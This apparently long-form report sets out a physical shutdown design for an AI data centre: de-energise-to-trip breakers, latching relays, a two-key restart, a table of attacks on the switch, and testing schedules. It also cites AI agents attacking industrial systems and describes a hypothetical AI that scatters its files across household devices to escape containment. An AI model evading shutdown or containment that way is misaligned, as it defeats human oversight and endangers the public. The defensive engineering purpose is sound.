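Two security companies have tested models on industrial systems, and both have a commercial interest in alarming results. Booz Allen ran its tests in its own isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

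Frenos asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks without carrying them out. Three of them succeeded in about 90% of attempts, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, succeeded in 36%.

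Industrial equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, so a designer can't safely plan only for the attackers of the year it is installed. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, the tasks would become about 34 times as long in two years. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by six to ten months in 2025, and AISI later found a narrower gap, so criminals may soon have abilities that only leading companies have now.

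It is therefore safer to assume that the attacker controls every networked computer on the site, has read the building plans and can imitate any manager's voice. The attacker may also have one helper among the staff, but does not have a second and cannot move a hand-operated switch from a distance. This assumption is pessimistic, but it doesn't depend on next year's test results.

### Starting from the worst consequence

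Idaho National Laboratory, where the Aurora generator test took place, has developed a method called cyber-informed engineering for designing equipment on roughly this assumption. Engineers decide what must never happen, trace how the plant's computers could cause it, and then change the physical design so that the computers can't.

Suppose a waterworks adds a disinfectant that becomes harmful at ten times the normal dose. The usual security measures would try to keep intruders out of the dosing pump's controller. A cyber-informed engineer might also fit a smaller pump that, even at full speed, can deliver only three times the normal dose. An intruder could not use that pump to poison anyone, but could still spoil the water's taste or switch off the disinfectant, which would need a separate remedy.

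Steffenson, a manager at the laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that AI strengthens the case for this method because defenders can no longer count on catching up each time attackers improve. Owners should keep defending their networks, but the most important functions should not depend on those defences holding. The aim is to limit the damage an intruder can do without disconnecting everything.

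Steffenson also argues that redesign is becoming better value as the cost of constant monitoring rises, but gives no figures. For an existing plant, new pumps and pipes may still cost more than the owner can afford. A physical limit can also prevent a necessary change, for example if the waterworks needs a much larger dose to deal with contamination.

The method is harder to apply to an AI site because the danger comes from computing, which is the site's purpose, so engineers cannot remove it by installing smaller equipment, as they might with a pump. They can still identify the consequence to avoid, which is the AI continuing to act on the outside world after somebody has decided to stop it, and then make sure that no computer can prevent the stop.

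### Falling rods and latches

Nuclear reactors are an example of how to design a shutdown that does not depend on a command arriving. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnetic latches hold the control rods above the core. When the current to the latches stops, the rods fall under their own weight, usually within about three seconds, and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Under this principle, called de-energise-to-trip, an operator's button, an automatic signal and a power failure all shut down the reactor in the same way.

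In a boiling-water reactor, the rods enter from below, so gravity would pull them out of the core. Each rod has a nearby tank of pressurised water or gas that drives it upwards. Either way, the energy for the stop is stored in advance, as a raised weight or as pressure. A breaker can also store energy in advance, in a compressed spring.

The principle doesn't protect against every fault. The stuck breakers at Salem kept the current flowing, so the rods stayed up. A damaged cable can also touch a live wire and keep a latch or coil powered after its switch has opened.

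Once a system has stopped, a latch keeps it off, which is the last step of the shutdown chain. A common latch uses a relay that supplies its own coil:

1. Somebody presses the reset button, which sends current to the coil.
2. The coil closes a contact that also carries current to the coil, so the relay stays closed after the person lets go.
3. If any switch in the circuit opens, the coil loses its current and the contact opens.
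4. When the switch closes again, the coil gets nothing, because its own contact is still open. Somebody has to press reset.

The reset must be on site and have no network connection, or an intruder could trigger it remotely. To require two people for a restart, engineers can wire two key switches in series, too far apart for one person to turn both at once. Springs should return the keys to "off" so that nobody can leave one turned for convenience.

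### A design for a 100 MW site

Consider a hypothetical AI data centre that draws 100 MW from the grid, half of it for computers and the rest mainly for cooling. It has ten halls, each with 5 MW of computers. Every hall has two electrical feeds, and either can carry the full load. Batteries support both feeds, and diesel generators take over in a long power cut. The shutdown function does six things:

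1. It cuts the site's outside network links first, by switching off the equipment that sends light into the optical cables.
2. It then cuts power to the computers, using breakers placed after the batteries, the generators and any maintenance bypass.
3. It leaves the cooling, lighting and fire protection running on a separate supply.
4. It accepts a signed stop order from outside, through a receiver that can open the shutdown circuit but can't close it.
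5. It shows the current in each of the 20 feeds on simple meters with their own wiring.
6. It keeps the breakers open until two people turn their keys on site.

The network links are cut before the power because some server cabinets contain small batteries that may keep the machines running briefly. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers more generally to prepare containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". Staff who are only mildly suspicious can cut the links and leave the computers on while they investigate. Dropping 50 MW of computing at once should not cause problems for a large grid, so this site doesn't need a staged shutdown, although a site on a small island might.

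If each feed had one breaker with the earlier failure probability of 0.0044, there would be an 8.4% chance that at least one of the 20 breakers would stick and leave a hall running. The design therefore puts two breakers in series on every feed. This reduces the chance to about 0.5%, based on the earlier figure of 0.00025 for two channels that share some faults. Using breakers from different makers would reduce it further.

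The design uses four separate circuits to hold the 40 breakers closed, two for the first feed in every hall and two for the second. On each feed, one circuit holds the first breaker and the other holds the second. If one circuit held all 40, a single broken wire would stop the whole site, and a single short to a live cable could prevent any shutdown.

A broken wire now opens one breaker on one feed in each hall, and the other feed carries the load. If a fault keeps one circuit live, the partner circuit still opens its breaker on the same feed. Every hall, the control room and the guard post have a stop button that any member of staff can press without asking permission. Pressing any of them breaks all four circuits at once.

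The receiver for outside orders also has a contact in each circuit. It opens these contacts if it receives a valid stop order or goes 12 hours without a valid message of any kind. An alarm alerts staff after one hour without a valid message, which gives them time to repair an ordinary fault.

### Six attacks on the design

| Attack | What happens | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody blocks the stop order | Staff can press a button, and the receiver stops the site after 12 hours of silence | The AI may run for up to 12 hours if staff don't know that anyone wants a stop |
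| Somebody forges a stop order | The site stops without cause and stays off until two people reset it | The owner loses hours of work, and a thief with many sites' keys could stop them all |
| The screens show false readings | The separate meters still show which feeds carry current | Staff may never learn that the AI is misbehaving |
| An intruder controls the site's controllers | The generators may start, but the open breakers are between them and the computers | An intruder in the receiver can block outside orders, though the buttons still work |
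| An insider helps the attacker | One person can stop the site but can't restart it alone | One person might secretly bypass part of the circuit |
| Somebody tries to restart the site remotely | The breakers have no closing motors, so nothing happens | Somebody on site could run a cable from the cooling supply |

A forged shutdown order does the least damage, because stopping one site for a few hours is expensive but recoverable. The receiver therefore acts on an order at once, without waiting for a second confirmation. As with chip licences, separate keys limit the damage if one is stolen.

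Insiders are harder to defend against. Technicians have to open the breaker cabinets for maintenance, and one of them could fit a wire that keeps a circuit live. Each feed has two circuits, so a single bypass would not prevent the shutdown. The owner can put the two circuits in separate cabinets and give the keys to different teams, so that no one works on both. Two insiders working together could still defeat the design, at least until the next test.

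The two restart keys should also belong to different teams. Two engineers from the same shift may trust each other too much, or face the same pressure from a manager to get the servers running. If one keyholder works in security and has no production targets, the pair is more likely to notice a bad reason for restarting.

After the two have turned their keys, the site should start in the "safe mode" that Gruetzemacher suggests for AI data centres, in which staff run checks before full operation resumes. In this design, the outside links would stay off during that time, and the servers would start from clean software that staff had stored offline. If the servers instead automatically loaded the suspect model's files from their disks, the restart would bring back the problem that caused the stop.

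### Problems the switch doesn't solve

Even a perfect switch stops only the machines connected to it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its files among many household devices before people contain it. A small program then monitors the news for signs that the restrictions are ending and, when it finds them, puts the AI back together. Nobody has documented such a case, and a system running across so many slow connections might barely work. But a data centre's switch would not affect it, so the limit on outgoing traffic described earlier is a better protection.

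The design doesn't help people recognise the danger either, and recognising it was OpenAI's main problem in July 2026. The four circuits and 40 breakers would also have no effect if the owner refused to press the button.

People may also hesitate because a stop would hurt others. Gruetzemacher proposes that the harm that justifies a containment measure should be roughly as large as the harm the measure would cause. If p is the probability that the danger is real, D the damage it would do and C the cost of stopping, then stopping makes sense when

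pD > C

Suppose the danger, if real, would cause $1 billion in damage. If shutting down for a day costs the owner $3 million in lost computing, a 0.3% chance that the danger is real is enough to justify the shutdown. If hospitals and airlines depend on the site and a shutdown would cost $300 million, staff would need to be at least 30% sure that the danger is real. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare society for emergency shutdowns, so that leaders are more willing to order them. For a data centre, that could mean that its most important customers keep a way to work without it.

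Finally, many large breakers contain electronics that determine when they trip, and some makers sell them with network connections. The spring and the coil have to work even if the electronics fail or an intruder controls them. An owner can check this on a sample of breakers but has to trust that the rest are the same.

### Testing without stopping the site

Because each hall has two feeds, staff can test the breakers while the servers run. They first check that the second feed is healthy, then open one breaker on the first feed and watch the meter fall to zero. They close the breaker by hand and move on to the next. If the second feed has a hidden fault, the hall loses power, so the first tests should ideally take place between training runs.

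A partial test like this misses some faults, such as a stop button that breaks only three of its four circuits. Let F be the fraction of hidden failures that the partial test reveals. If staff carry out partial tests every T₁ hours and full tests every T₂ hours, the average probability of failure on demand for one channel is about

PFD ≈ FλT₁/2 + (1 − F)λT₂/2

Suppose the failure rate is one in a million hours, as before, and partial tests find 90% of faults. With a partial test every month and a full test every three years, the probability of failure on demand is about 0.0016, compared with 0.0044 for a yearly full test without partial tests. The 10% of faults that partial tests miss account for 80% of that 0.0016. If staff keep the monthly partial tests and do the full test every year, the probability falls to about 0.0008.

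In a full drill, somebody presses the real shutdown button. The owner can do this one hall at a time, when a hall is due for maintenance or its work has just been saved, and for the whole site before it opens and after major changes. The drill should time every step from the first alarm until the last meter reads zero. Some drills should take place at night, some with the telephones off, and some with a caller who sounds like the chief executive and insists that the alarm is false. Staff who have practised ignoring that call are more likely to ignore a similar one during an attack.

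Grid operators, police and government agencies can join larger exercises. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* recommends that companies take part in Cyber Storm, a national exercise that CISA holds every two years. Such an exercise could show whether the people authorised to order a shutdown know how to reach the people who can carry it out.

The owner should also hire outsiders to attack the design. They would start with control of every computer on the site, because the design assumes an attacker has it. They would then try to keep a hall running after somebody presses the button, stop the site with a false order, and restart it remotely. They could use the best AI models available. Sabin notes that even a failed attack can disrupt industrial systems, which may react badly to unexpected traffic. The outsiders should therefore work on a copy of the equipment or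 in a hall that is out of service. People who built the system should not choose the attacks or write the report.

Test records provide evidence of how reliable the shutdown equipment is. If a breaker has a probability p of failing a test, the chance that n tests in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.005 and n = 600, that is about 5%, so after 600 consecutive successes the owner can be fairly confident that fewer than one test in 200 would fail. Monthly tests of 40 breakers would produce 600 results in 15 months. Reaching the same confidence for the whole site with one full drill a year would take 600 years. Neither calculation accounts for failures caused by an intelligent attacker.

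The records should include every spurious trip, bypass and dismissed alarm, with the reason. If someone from outside the control room at the Saudi refinery had reviewed a month of dismissed key-switch alerts together, they would have had good reason to go and turn the keys.
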